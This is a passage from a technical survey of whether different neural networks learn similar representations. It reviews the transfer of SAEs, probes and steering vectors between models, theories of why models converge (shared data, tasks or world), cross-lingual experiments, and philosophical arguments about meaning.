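The transferred SAEs are too inaccurate to use as they are. On Gemma 2 9B, the transferred SAE leaves twice as much variance unexplained as the original on the 2B model. Transferred SAEs are more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, an SAE initialized with transferred weights reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less compute than one initialized randomly, even counting the compute used to fit the maps.

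This method saves computation only if someone already has the small model's SAE or wants it anyway. Chen and colleagues estimate that a full training run takes 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations for the small Pythia model's SAE and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for the large one's, so halving the large SAE's training saves less than training the small SAE takes. The transferred features also changed less during training than random ones did. This helps efficiency, but it also means that the features in the finished dictionary depend partly on the small model. Since SAEs trained from different seeds learn different features, a resemblance between the original dictionary and the transferred one should not count as evidence that the two models have similar representations.

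Probes transferred better. Chen and colleagues applied probes trained on Pythia-70M for eight tasks to Pythia-160M without retraining. Probes that used all of a layer's activations were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. Those that used only a few SAE features usually beat probes that used random features, but they did poorly at recognizing programming languages and human languages until retrained.

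Steering gave the most uneven results. For each of 20 European languages, Chen and colleagues computed the average difference between a model's activations on that language and on English, then used this vector to make the model answer English prompts in that language. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B answered in the intended language, over 163 prompts, with its own vector and with a vector from the 2B model.

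| Language | Own vector | Transferred vector |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

The 9B model must represent Greek in a usable way, since its own vector works. The transfer may have failed because of the map, which Chen and colleagues fitted on English-dominated web text. Transfer worked better for languages that were more common in that text. For French, however, the transferred vector works and the native one mostly fails. The model's own vector is therefore not always the best one available, and comparison with a poor native vector can make a transfer look better than it is.

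Chen and colleagues also asked which kinds of features transfer. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, as in "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" and "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a feature structural if it was active on all versions of a sentence, and semantic otherwise. Between the two GPT-2 models, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or badly. This agrees with the earlier finding that the best-matched features of different models are often simple.

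All of these pairs come from one family, with the same tokenizer and training data. The results are good evidence that a model's size need not change its representations much, but they provide little evidence about models from different developers.

### Steering vectors in other models

Attempts to transfer steering began slightly earlier. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) used a linear map between word embeddings to transfer a learned steering matrix from GPT-2 Large to models of other sizes, up to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) similarly transferred steering vectors within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families, using a map fitted to the vectors the models use to score possible next words.

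Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that an affine map relates the representations of any two models with the same tokenizer and training data. They fitted maps between Gemma 2 2B and 9B on ten million tokens of general text. On most of their multiple-choice tests of behavior, a transferred steering vector changed the larger model's preferences much as the model's own vector did. A vector that affects whether a model declines requests also transferred in both directions, though this comparison used only 15 responses at each steering strength. Their formula adds the map's constant shift to the steering vector. The derivation above shows that this shift should cancel, so including it gives every transferred vector a component unrelated to the concept.

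Bello and colleagues left open whether the hypothesis holds across model families, partly because different tokenizers make it harder to pair activations. They describe concurrent work by Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues, who mainly used a nonlinear map and reported mixed or negative results for affine maps. Oozeer and colleagues also fitted their map on the same data they used to compute the steering vectors, which can make a transfer look more successful than it is.

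The same problem affects the most striking early result of transfer across model families. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) transferred vectors for eleven concepts, such as happiness and sycophancy, between Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The transferred vector moved the target model in the intended direction in 212 of 216 cases, and it generally worked about as well as the target's own vector.

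In these tests, however, they fitted each map on the same texts that defined the concept. Each concept had at most 1,000 pairs of texts, while the models represent each token with several thousand numbers. With fewer texts than dimensions, a linear map can generally send the source's representation of every text exactly to the target's. For seven of the concepts, the steering vector is an average difference between these representations, so such a map must also send the source's vector to the target's. This would happen even if the source represented the texts at random. It would also happen if the texts were paired wrongly, as long as positive examples were paired with positive ones and negative with negative.

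In a harder test, Huang and colleagues fitted the map on texts about a different concept, and 17 of 216 cases failed. Failures were still rare, but any improvement over the unsteered model counted as a success. Qwen2 7B, for example, scored 3.82 out of 10 for happiness without steering and 7.04 with its own vector. A vector from Llama 3.1 raised the score to 7.42, while one from Llama 2 raised it only to 3.88. The results suggest that some steering vectors transfer between model families, but less reliably than the first test implied.

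### Reading and steering across families

The most careful comparison so far, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026), transferred probes and steering vectors in both directions between each pair of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. It fitted the maps between models only on neutral text, using 12,800 Wikipedia passages. It also set the strength of each steering vector so that it changed the target model's predictions on unrelated sentences by a fixed amount, because a stronger push could otherwise be mistaken for a better direction.

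The table gives the performance of transferred tools as a percentage of the performance of the target model's own tools. For probes, the percentage compares only the parts of the scores above chance. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

| Concept | Transferred probes | Transferred steering vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness of an answer | 81 to 91% | 44 to 69% |
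| Positive or negative sentiment | 86 to 91% | 65 to 93% |
| Whether the model can answer a question | 89 to 96% | 30 to 79% |

These results are encouraging because the three models come from different developers and the maps were fitted without any examples of the concepts. They also suggest that the models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed. Sadeghi and Becker are cautious about this comparison. The probe score has a ceiling, so a probe can become noticeably worse at separating the classes and lose little of its score. On a scale without this ceiling, the probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept only 65 to 79%, although they still did better than steering in 9 of 12 cases. The maps also explained just 13 to 47% of the variance on texts about these two concepts, compared with 48 to 70% on neutral text, so some of the steering loss may come from the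 maps rather than from a difference between the models.

The choice of map mattered as much as the algebra suggests. When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering vector rule to transfer probes to Gemma, the probes kept at most 17% of their performance, and one did worse than chance.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, computed steering directions without labelled examples. For each word, they found the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many contexts. They fitted a single rotation between two models' directions for 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions for 300 other words. Across 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families, they measured how steering with a transferred direction changed the probabilities of about 2,500 other words. These changes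 correlated at 0.72 to 0.78, depending on the layer, with those caused by the target model's own direction for the same word. When they fitted the rotation on wrongly paired words, the correlation was zero or negative.

A rotation can't stretch the space, so it has much less freedom than a general linear map, yet it achieved 92% of the general map's correlation. The map itself is therefore unlikely to create the agreement. But when each of two models was steered with its own direction for the same word, the changes in the two models correlated at only about 0.44, so the same word evidently has somewhat different associations in different models.

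Murphy and Brostow also transferred directions between language models and 19 image classifiers that had never been trained on text. The transferred directions raised the score of the right word or class in all 437 pairs, but their effect was only 20 to 23% as large as that of the receiving model's own direction. About two thirds of the increase in a class's score was shared with closely related classes, so much of what transferred was a broad category, such as "dog", rather than a particular breed. The earlier comparisons of neighbors in large collections of images and captions also suggested that much of what models share is broad categories.

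### What a successful transfer establishes

A transferred probe that works without retraining shows that the information is present in the target and that the map finds it. It does not show that the target uses the information, or even that the probe's direction is good for steering the model's behavior. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the direction that best detected truthful answers had only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the average difference between true and false answers. In Gemma, this average difference steered the model even though it was a poor probe, with a score of 0.596 where chance is 0.5.

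A successfully transferred steering vector shows that a direction in the target model has a similar effect to one in the source, at least on the behavior tested. It doesn't show that the two models represent the concept along corresponding directions, because many directions can, for example, make a model's writing more cheerful. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen into Gemma, the transferred vectors had almost no similarity to Gemma's own vector (cosines of −0.17 and −0.02) but had about 70% of its effect.

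Similar representations do not guarantee similar effects. Murphy and Brostow found that DINOv2 and DINOv3, image models trained without labels, have activations similar to those of language models. But after they added a simple classifier to these models, the arrangement of the directions that promote each class resembled the arrangement in language models less than that of networks with random layers did.

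Neither kind of transfer shows that a circuit carries over, because a map between two layers contains no information about the components before or after them. A circuit is a set of connected components, such as particular attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens), that together carry out a computation. Explanations of a model's behavior usually refer to circuits, for example by claiming that one feature switches off a certain head.

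Chen and colleagues tested one explanation of this kind. In GPT-2 small, they found a feature that reduces the activity of a later attention head. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, the feature had the same effect on one head there. But it also increased attention activity in GPT-2 medium, which they call mysterious. The original explanation was therefore at best partly true of GPT-2 medium, even though the two models belong to the same family.

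Models can also differ in the stage at which they process something. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that researchers can switch a model's output between English and Chinese in four model families, but that the layers where this works best differ considerably between models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested inserting whole activation states from one model into another while it writes. For three pairs of models with similar designs, a learned map could pick out the matching state in the other model 45 to 50% of the time, but the insertion worked only for some architectures. The paper describes its positive results as transfer of "the representational vehicle, not of meaning".

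### Checks for a careful transfer

Any transfer needs a comparison with maps and directions that should not work. A matrix of random numbers is the easiest control but the weakest, because it has not been fitted to anything. A map fitted on wrongly paired texts or words, like Murphy and Brostow's, is a much stronger control because it has the same flexibility as the real one. Steering with a random direction that disturbs the model as much as the transferred one also helps, since some behaviors change under almost any disturbance. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models toward admitting ignorance, even random directions made them withdraw up to 9% of their more uncertain wrong answers.

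A random control can also mislead if it has the wrong scale. Bello and colleagues used a linear map to predict the 16,384 feature directions of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B from those of an SAE for the 9B model. The error was about 114, far lower than for random matrices, and they took this as strong evidence of a shared space. But if each direction has length 1, as is usual for SAEs, the directions have a combined norm of √16,384 = 128, and an error of 114 leaves 79% of the squared norm unexplained. Fitting 3,584 unrelated predictors would leave about 78%, so the result is no better than chance. The random matrices may have done worse only because their entries were larger.

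A transferred tool also needs to be compared with the target model's own tool, and the comparison is informative only if the target's own tool works. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarizes a study by Agarwal of 20 ordered pairs of models, in which transferred vectors had a success rate of 71.0% and native ones 68.0%. The baseline was 65.7%, so there was very little effect to transfer, and the apparent advantage of the transferred vectors was not statistically significant.

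Researchers should fit the map on text that excludes the examples used to define or test the concept. They should then report how well it predicts the target model's activations on the concept's own texts, as Sadeghi and Becker did. A map that fits well on average can still fit poorly on Greek, source code or the special markers that separate turns in a conversation. Chen and colleagues fitted their map on text without such markers, and they suspect this is why vectors for following formatting instructions transferred badly.

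To support a claim about how the target model works, researchers also have to intervene in that model. If a transferred feature influences an answer, removing it should change the answer, and adding it should have the opposite effect without disturbing much else. To support a claim about a circuit, they have to find the circuit's components again in the target and test the links between them. The transferred feature can suggest where to look, but the later work is the same as for a new model.

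The hardest check concerns what the source lacks. A dictionary transferred from a small model has no feature for a concept that only the large model represents, and its other features may look perfectly sensible. One place to search is the part of the target's activations that a round trip through the source loses,

h_B − (U(V h_B + v) + u).

For Gemma 2, replacing the 9B model's activations with their round-trip version raised its loss by 13%, so the lost information affects the model's predictions. Some of it may be information that a linear map cannot preserve, and some may be features that the 2B model never learned. Chen and colleagues suspect that larger models use much of their extra space for increasingly specific concepts. The earlier test for features found only in a larger model would help distinguish these explanations. Training several SAEs per model for that test would use much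 of the compute that transfer saves, but a safety monitor built only from transferred features could not detect a concept that is new in the larger model.

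## Shared data, shared tasks or a shared world as the cause

Probes and steering vectors often keep working when a linear map carries them from one model into another, but this does not explain why the two models are so similar. There are several possible explanations, and they make different predictions. The models may have learned from the same examples, been trained on the same task, or been given similar designs. Or their data, even if different, may have come from the same world, as the platonic hypothesis holds.

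| Explanation | What should make models more alike | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping data | Having more training examples in common | Strong agreement between models with no examples in common |
| Similar tasks | Learning to predict the same things | Equal agreement between models whatever their tasks |
| Similar architecture | Having the same design | Equal agreement between models of very different designs |
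| A common world | Learning from data about the same things, in any form | No more agreement than between models whose data are about different things |

Several of these causes may operate at once. Shared design produces some similarity by itself, since even untrained language models score high on similarity. But it is probably not the main cause of similarity between trained models, because Wang and colleagues found that replacing a transformer with a Mamba model lowered the match between features only slightly more than changing the random seed did.

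### From co-occurrence to a similarity matrix

Huh and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that a shared world causes representations to converge. They model the world as a sequence of separate events. A camera turns each event into an image, a writer turns it into a word, and networks learn only from these observations.

The argument starts with how often two observations, a and b, occur close together in time. Their pointwise mutual information is

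PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a pair of nearby observations consists of a and b. Suppose dogs have a frequency of 0.1 and sleds a frequency of 0.05, and they co-occur with a probability of 0.02. If they were unrelated, they would co-occur with a probability of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. They actually do so four times as often, so their PMI is log 4, or about 1.39.

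Suppose a network is trained to distinguish real pairs of nearby observations from random pairs, a form of contrastive training, and receives equal numbers of each. A dog and a sled are four times as likely to appear as a real pair as a random one, so the odds that the pair is real are 4 to 1. The logarithm of these odds is 1.39, the same as the PMI. With ten random pairs for every real one, the odds fall to 0.4 to 1 and their logarithm to −0.92. The logarithm falls by the same amount for every pair, so it equals the PMI minus a constant.

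If the network computes the log odds as an inner product of two representations, the best possible network therefore satisfies

f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c

for every pair, where c is a constant. The left side is an entry in the network's similarity matrix. Two networks that reach this optimum have the same similarity matrix up to a constant, whatever their seeds or designs.

Vectors with exactly these inner products do not always exist. Huh and colleagues prove that such vectors exist if the world is smooth enough, but their proof assumes that no two different events occur together more often than by chance, so it does not cover the dog and the sled. They concede that the condition is somewhat strict, and argue that convergence does not require an exact match.

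Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, raise further objections. A PMI matrix for real data would cover billions of items, while representations have at most a few thousand dimensions, so the equation can hold even approximately only if a few thousand directions capture most of the matrix. Bangachev et al. know of no evidence that they do. Models like CLIP also learn a scaling factor for their scores during training, which changes the optimal geometry. Finally, it is unclear what the argument implies for models without contrastive training, including ordinary language models.

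The last objection seems the most serious. There is a connection between the two kinds of training, since a language model scores each possible next word y after a text x by an inner product f(x)·g(y), where g(y) is a vector for the word. If its predictions are perfect, then

f(x)·g(y) = PMI(x, y) + log P(y) + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for all words. PMI appears here too, but it relates texts to next words. The similarity matrix contains inner products between two texts, f(x)·f(x′), and this equation does not determine them.

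### From the data to the world

Huh and colleagues extend the argument from observations to the events behind them by assuming that each event produces exactly one observation of a given kind and that each observation comes from exactly one event. Counting observations is then the same as counting events. If images of sleds and the word "sled" both appear exactly when there is a sled, the images, the words and the events all have the same PMI. A vision network and a language network would then both arrive at the similarity matrix of the events, up to a constant, even if neither was trained on images paired with captions.

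This step fails if the match is not one to one. Suppose half of the dogs in the example are huskies and half are retrievers, so each breed has a frequency of 0.05. Images distinguish the breeds, but the text uses the word "dog" for both. Huskies co-occur with sleds at a frequency of 0.0195 and retrievers at 0.0005, which add up to the original 0.02.

| Pair | Ratio to chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|
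| Image of a husky, image of a sled | 7.8 | 2.05 |
| Image of a retriever, image of a sled | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| "Dog", "sled" | 4 | 1.39 |

The best possible vision network represents huskies, but not retrievers, as similar to sleds, while the language network has a single representation for both breeds. Each network has learned its own data perfectly, so more data of the same kind would not make their representations match.

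Each event also has to appear equally often in both kinds of data. Newspapers report plane crashes far more often than safe landings, while a camera at an airport records mostly safe landings. A text network and a vision network trained on such data would learn different PMI values even if every observation matched exactly one event. Bangachev and colleagues likewise object that different datasets may not have similar PMI matrices.

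Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument strictly holds only when observations correspond one-to-one with events. It is best understood as explaining how networks could converge on a model of the world without sharing data. It also implies that vision and language models should agree more when captions distinguish more events, and they did agree more when the captions were longer.

### Colors in pixels and in words

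Huh and colleagues derived one layout of colors from the pointwise mutual information between the colors of nearby pixels, and two more from two language models' representations of color words. After they rotated and rescaled each layout to fit a color space designed to match human perception, all three were roughly the same. The resemblance does not depend on contrastive training, because it appeared both with SimCSE, which had contrastive training, and with RoBERTa, which had only learned to predict missing words.

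The color layout from images was computed without a neural network, so shared architecture cannot explain why the layouts look alike. Similar colors will be close together in almost any photograph, because nearby pixels usually belong to the same surface and its shading changes gradually. Models trained on text arrange color words in much the same way, which is more surprising. According to Huh and colleagues, Abdou and colleagues had already found this in 2021, and the resemblance to human perception increased with model size. Pixels and words do not match one to one, since "red" covers many pixel colors. The layouts can evidently agree roughly without a one-to-one match, at least in a domain as simple as color.

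### Varying the data and the task

Experiments can separate the effects of data and task by varying one while holding the other constant. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, did this with pairs of small networks of the same design. They trained image classifiers, networks that compress and reconstruct images (VAEs), and small language models, using ten random seeds for the image models and six for the language models.

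The experiment varied the share of training examples that the two networks had in common from 0 to 100%, while keeping the classes or kind of text the same. CKA generally rose with this share, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of test data, with a few exceptions among the VAEs. Even with no examples in common, both networks learned from the same collection. The experiment therefore measures the effect of sharing particular examples, which may be much smaller than the effect of sharing a source.

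To vary the task, Li and colleagues created images that each combine a shape, a digit and a color. Both networks in a pair trained on the same images, but the overlap between their labels varied. At the lowest level of overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, each learned two attributes, one of which they had in common. At the highest level, both learned all three. CKA between the two networks rose with the overlap, and differences in the images cannot explain this trend because both networks saw the same ones.

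However, the number of classes rose too, from 8 or 10 at the lowest level to 800 at the highest. A network trained to classify shape, digit and color must represent more of each image than one trained to classify only shape. Two networks that classify all three might be more alike for that reason alone. A better test would compare two networks that both learn only shape with a pair in which one learns shape and the other learns digit.

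Li and colleagues compared the causes by computing the mutual information between the amount of overlap and CKA. Mutual information measures how much one can infer about either quantity from the other.

| What overlapped | Mutual information with CKA |
|---|---|
| Training examples | 0.360 |
| Task, with the same images | 0.566 |
| Both together | 0.747 |

We cannot conclude from these numbers that tasks have a larger effect than data. A tiny rise in CKA gives high mutual information if it is consistent enough, and the highest possible mutual information depends on the number of overlap levels. The figure for tasks also comes from only one dataset and one network design.

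When data and task overlap increased together, two of the three image datasets showed the opposite trend on familiar images, with CKA falling as the networks shared more classes. Li and colleagues attribute this to a wider spread of the representations, but uniform rescaling does not affect CKA, so a wider spread alone cannot explain the drop. They acknowledge that their networks are small and that they did not test the effect of architecture, since both networks in each pair had the same design.

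*The role of shared labels and experiences in representational alignment* describes simulations that suggest shared tasks make representations more similar. Networks with more similar visual experience had more similar representations. Giving them category names increased the similarity and made similar visual experience much less important. A shared task can thus partly make up for different data. Most large language models are trained on the same basic task and overlapping data, so similarity between them is weak evidence that a shared world is the cause.

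### When equal predictions force similar representations

There is also a mathematical reason why the same task and the same source of data might be enough. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied networks that compute probabilities as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where f(x) is the last hidden layer's representation of the input and the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Many classifiers and language models, including GPT-2, have this form. Roeder and colleagues proved that if two such networks assign the same probabilities to every output for every input, their representations differ only by an invertible linear map.

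The proof is short. Take two possible next words, "cat" and "dog". Dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum, which leaves

log [p(cat | x) / p(dog | x)] = f(x)·(g(cat) − g(dog)).

For a second network with the same probabilities, f* and g*, the left side is the same, so

f(x)·(g(cat) − g(dog)) = f*(x)·(g*(cat) − g*(dog)).

If the representations have M dimensions, we choose M pairs of words whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both networks. With these vectors as the columns of the matrices L and L*, the M equations become

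Lᵀf(x) = L*ᵀf*(x), so f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L*ᵀf*(x).

The matrix that converts one representation into the other depends only on the words, so it is the same for every input. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so there are many pairs to choose from.

The theorem covers only the last hidden layer. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 using SVCCA and found that the last layers were more similar across sizes than three earlier ones. The linear map may stretch the space, so the representations of two networks with identical predictions can still have different neighbors and a low CKA.

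The proof does not require the data to describe the world accurately. Two networks that perfectly predicted the text of horoscopes would have linearly related representations even if the horoscopes were false. Models that share a task and a source of data should therefore converge to some extent, whether or not they have learned anything true.

Real networks never make exactly the same predictions, and nearly equal predictions guarantee much less about how similar the networks' representations are than identical predictions do. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) measured the difference between predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is closely related to the error that language models are trained to reduce. They constructed pairs of networks and scaled up the output vectors. The KL divergence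 fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation between the representations stayed at or below 0.001.

The construction uses the fact that a confident network assigns almost no probability to wrong answers. Suppose two networks are nearly certain that a photograph shows a cat. If one gives most of the tiny remaining probability to "dog" and the other gives most of it to "spaceship", the KL divergence between their outputs is still small, but the photograph is near very different images in their representations.

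Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in two networks trained on CIFAR-10. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The networks had almost equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but the KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, so the predictions were not close. Their representations also had only two dimensions, which leaves little room for a class to be near all the classes it resembles. The example shows that similar performance does not guarantee similar representations, but it does not show that representations naturally differ this way when predictions are nearly equal.

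Nielsen and colleagues proved that representations must be similar when predictions are close by a stricter measure, a distance that also takes the log probabilities of unlikely answers into account. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves a related bound using logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities. It also derives a bound from the KL divergence for networks that never assign a probability below some minimum τ. This bound contains the factor |log τ|/√τ, which is at least about 2,400 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so two language models' predictions would have to be extremely close before it implied much about the similarity of their representations.

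Training may still favor similar solutions where the theorems do not require them. In a simple classification task, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks had more similar representations and, by the team's measure, closer predictions.

### Objects and attributes

Bangachev and colleagues propose that models converge on the attributes of objects. In their account, a representation is approximately a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute the object has:

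f(x) = Σ mᵢaᵢ + noise.

An object has the same attributes in every model, but the directions aᵢ, the weights mᵢ and the noise vary between models. If the directions are nearly at right angles and there is little noise, the inner product of two representations depends mostly on the attributes the objects share. Two models would then tend to agree that a husky is more like a wolf than like a sled, though they might disagree about how much more. This fits the earlier evidence that models agree better on neighbors than on distances.

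They tested this on 30 sets of representations from 24 vision, language and multimodal models. They trained an SAE on each set and found that neighbor overlap was usually higher between the SAE features than between the original activations, especially when one model processed images and the other text. Part of the increase may come from their filtering, which discarded any feature active on more than 10% of the items and so removed some of what most items have in common. Subtracting the average from the original activations does something similar, and it also increased agreement in their tests.

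Their other main result is that language models and text embedding models agreed more on common English words than on rare ones. As words became rarer, the overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/√frequency, as one would expect if each model estimates a word's position from a limited number of examples. The trend remained when they considered only single-token words or only words of one part of speech.

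This is good evidence that more data makes representations less noisy. But more data brings two noisy estimates of the same quantity closer together whether that quantity is a fact about the world or a habit of writers. The linear account doesn't settle this either, because shared attributes could come from the objects themselves or from the way people describe them. The models in these experiments also had at most 4 billion parameters.

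### Models trained on different languages

Models trained on different human languages provide a better test. An English model and a Chinese model can be trained on texts that share no sentences and hardly any words but describe much the same world. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) reported that a linear map could align BERT models trained separately on different languages.

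Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, tested this with a family of small models, each trained on one of nine languages. They gave each model translations of the same sentences and measured CKA at the last layer. As a baseline, they shuffled the sentences of one language. They repeated the test with five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups, trained on English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian.

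| Comparison | CKA for translations | CKA after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Nine languages, whole sentences | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Nine languages, individual words | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Five larger models, whole sentences | 0.71 | 0.18 |

Width and architecture cannot explain the difference between the columns, because shuffling changes neither. Learning to predict the next word is not enough either, because a shared task would not lead two models to match particular sentences unless their texts had some structure in common. But translations tend to have similar lengths and contain the same numbers and names, and shuffling does not control for that.

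Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested whether one model could use another's representations. They fitted a rotation on pairs of translated sentences, which let them identify the correct translation of a new sentence 88.7% of the time. They then used the same rotation on questions about capital cities. For example, they gave a German model a prompt about one country's capital, but replaced its representation of that country with an English model's rotated representation of another country.

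The replacement made the other country's capital a more likely answer in 66 to 85% of cases, depending on the language. The rate was 76 to 98% when the replacement came from the target model itself, and about 50% for random replacements. Zhou and colleagues say the replacement flipped the model's prediction, but this overstates the result, because they counted any increase in probability as a success. They also chose the layer at which the replacement began partly by how well the rotation worked. Still, they fitted the rotation on ordinary sentences rather than on capitals, so its success is hard to attribute to sentence length or shared numbers.

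Representations also agree more when the languages are more similar. CKA was 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic, and across all 36 pairs it fell as differences in syntax increased (a rank correlation of −0.64). *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces* (Patra, Moniz and colleagues, 2019) had reported the same tendency in older word vectors. Speakers of all these languages describe the same world, so some of the agreement probably comes from the languages themselves. Speakers of related languages may also write about more similar things, since they often live near each other.

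### Translations and shared topics

The test is weaker if the models learned from translations of the same texts. Zhou and colleagues checked 5,000 lines from each training corpus and found that at most 0.1% of the lines in each of the eight main non-English corpora were in English. Stray English text is therefore unlikely to have produced the agreement. But they identified only the language of each line, so they would not have detected a German page translated from English.

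In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) found that much web content has been translated into many languages, and that the low quality of these translations suggests machines produced them. This material makes up a large fraction of all web text in languages with few online resources. A Swahili model and an English model could therefore have learned from versions of many of the same documents, even if their training data had no sentences in common.

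Zhou and colleagues' results are weak evidence against translated pages being the main cause of agreement. If such pages were the main cause, one might expect the most agreement in languages where they are most common. But for English paired with Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek or Amharic, the difference between matched and shuffled CKA was 0.39 to 0.58, slightly less than the 0.62 for French and 0.59 for Chinese. The evidence is weak because these languages also differ from English in other ways and their corpora were noisier. A direct test would remove translated documents before training and measure how far agreement falls.

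Two corpora can cover the same topics even if neither is a translation of the other. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018) tested how much this matters by matching words across two languages without any example translations, using word vectors trained on parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia or medical texts. Accuracy was close to zero when the two corpora came from different domains. The word vectors may still have had something in common, because matching without examples is difficult. *IsoVec* (2022) lists domain as one of several reasons why word vectors from two languages fail to match, along with the languages themselves, the training algorithms and the amount of data.

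The result is still a problem for the simplest version of the common-world explanation. Parliamentary speeches and medical texts describe the same world, but they mention different parts of it, with very different frequencies. The PMI argument therefore predicts poor agreement, because it requires both networks to observe the same events equally often. The networks may be converging only on the parts of the world that both kinds of text describe.

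The text that language models learn from is also all written by humans. Zada, Nastase and Hasson (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space across different languages*, compared BERT models trained only on English, Chinese or French, using translations of *The Little Prince*. After a rotation to align them, the models' representations were notably similar. The researchers also trained a map from each model to the brain activity of people listening to the story in that model's language, and the map also predicted the brain activity of people who heard it in another language. They suggest that shared meaning arises from people's common environment and from the similar ways they interact with it and with each other. Comparing human languages cannot separate these two sources, because people everywhere have similar bodies and needs, which may lead them to divide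 the world into similar categories.

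## From similar geometry to shared conceptual role

The similarity between trained networks may come from their data, their tasks, the world, or the people who described it. Whatever the cause, one can still ask whether networks with similar representations mean the same things. The case for answering yes comes down to a short argument:

1. The similarity matrices of two networks agree.
2. If the matrices agree, corresponding concepts occupy matching positions in the two networks.
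3. A concept's position in a network is its conceptual role.
4. A concept's conceptual role fixes its meaning.
5. So the two networks share meanings.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise. The first is an experimental claim, and how well it holds depends on which networks are compared. Six language models agreed almost perfectly on which descriptions of similar images were most alike, while vision and language models agree mainly on broad categories. The other premises are in question even for the pairs that agree best.

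### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill come close to making this argument in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They were answering a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps an undersea cable and listens to two people on separate islands exchange messages. The octopus learns the patterns well enough to take over one side of the conversation, but if it had to find a coconut, it would not know what to look for. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn meanings, because it has no access to what the words refer to.

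Piantadosi and Hill reply that this assumes, without argument, that reference determines meaning. People understand "justice", though they can't point at it, and they can reason about the king of San Francisco, who does not exist. Even "postage stamp" doesn't seem to get its meaning from a set of objects. A stamp could be made of clear glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. People know the word without having considered all these cases. Roughly, they call something a postage stamp if one pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards became a way to pay, people knew at once that they could use them to buy stamps.

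On this view, to tell what a model means by its words, one has to examine how its internal states relate to each other. Knowing its architecture, training data and training objective isn't enough. Findings about representational geometry are therefore directly relevant, and Piantadosi and Hill cite several, including the match between language models' color words and human color perception. They don't claim that language models have everything that human meaning involves. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role that matters for some concepts but not others, and they expect that perception and action would make a model's concepts richer.

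In their account, text could be enough because people's concepts produced it, so it carries traces of how those concepts relate, just as the moon's movements carry enough traces of gravity for astronomers to work out a theory of it. They also cite a mathematical result that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of a single changing quantity. This is only an analogy, since nobody has shown that human thought and writing meet the conditions of such theorems, but it does make it harder to be sure in advance that text contains too little information. A 2022 survey of language researchers, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), found them about evenly split on whether a model could gain any real understanding of language from text alone.

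In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Akhil Ramidi and Kevin Scharp also accept that separately trained systems share a semantic structure, but reject the platonic account of it. They distinguish five claims that they think Huh and colleagues conflate: that a shared structure exists, that it is growing, that it is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. They defend the first claim, reject the last, and take no position on the other three.

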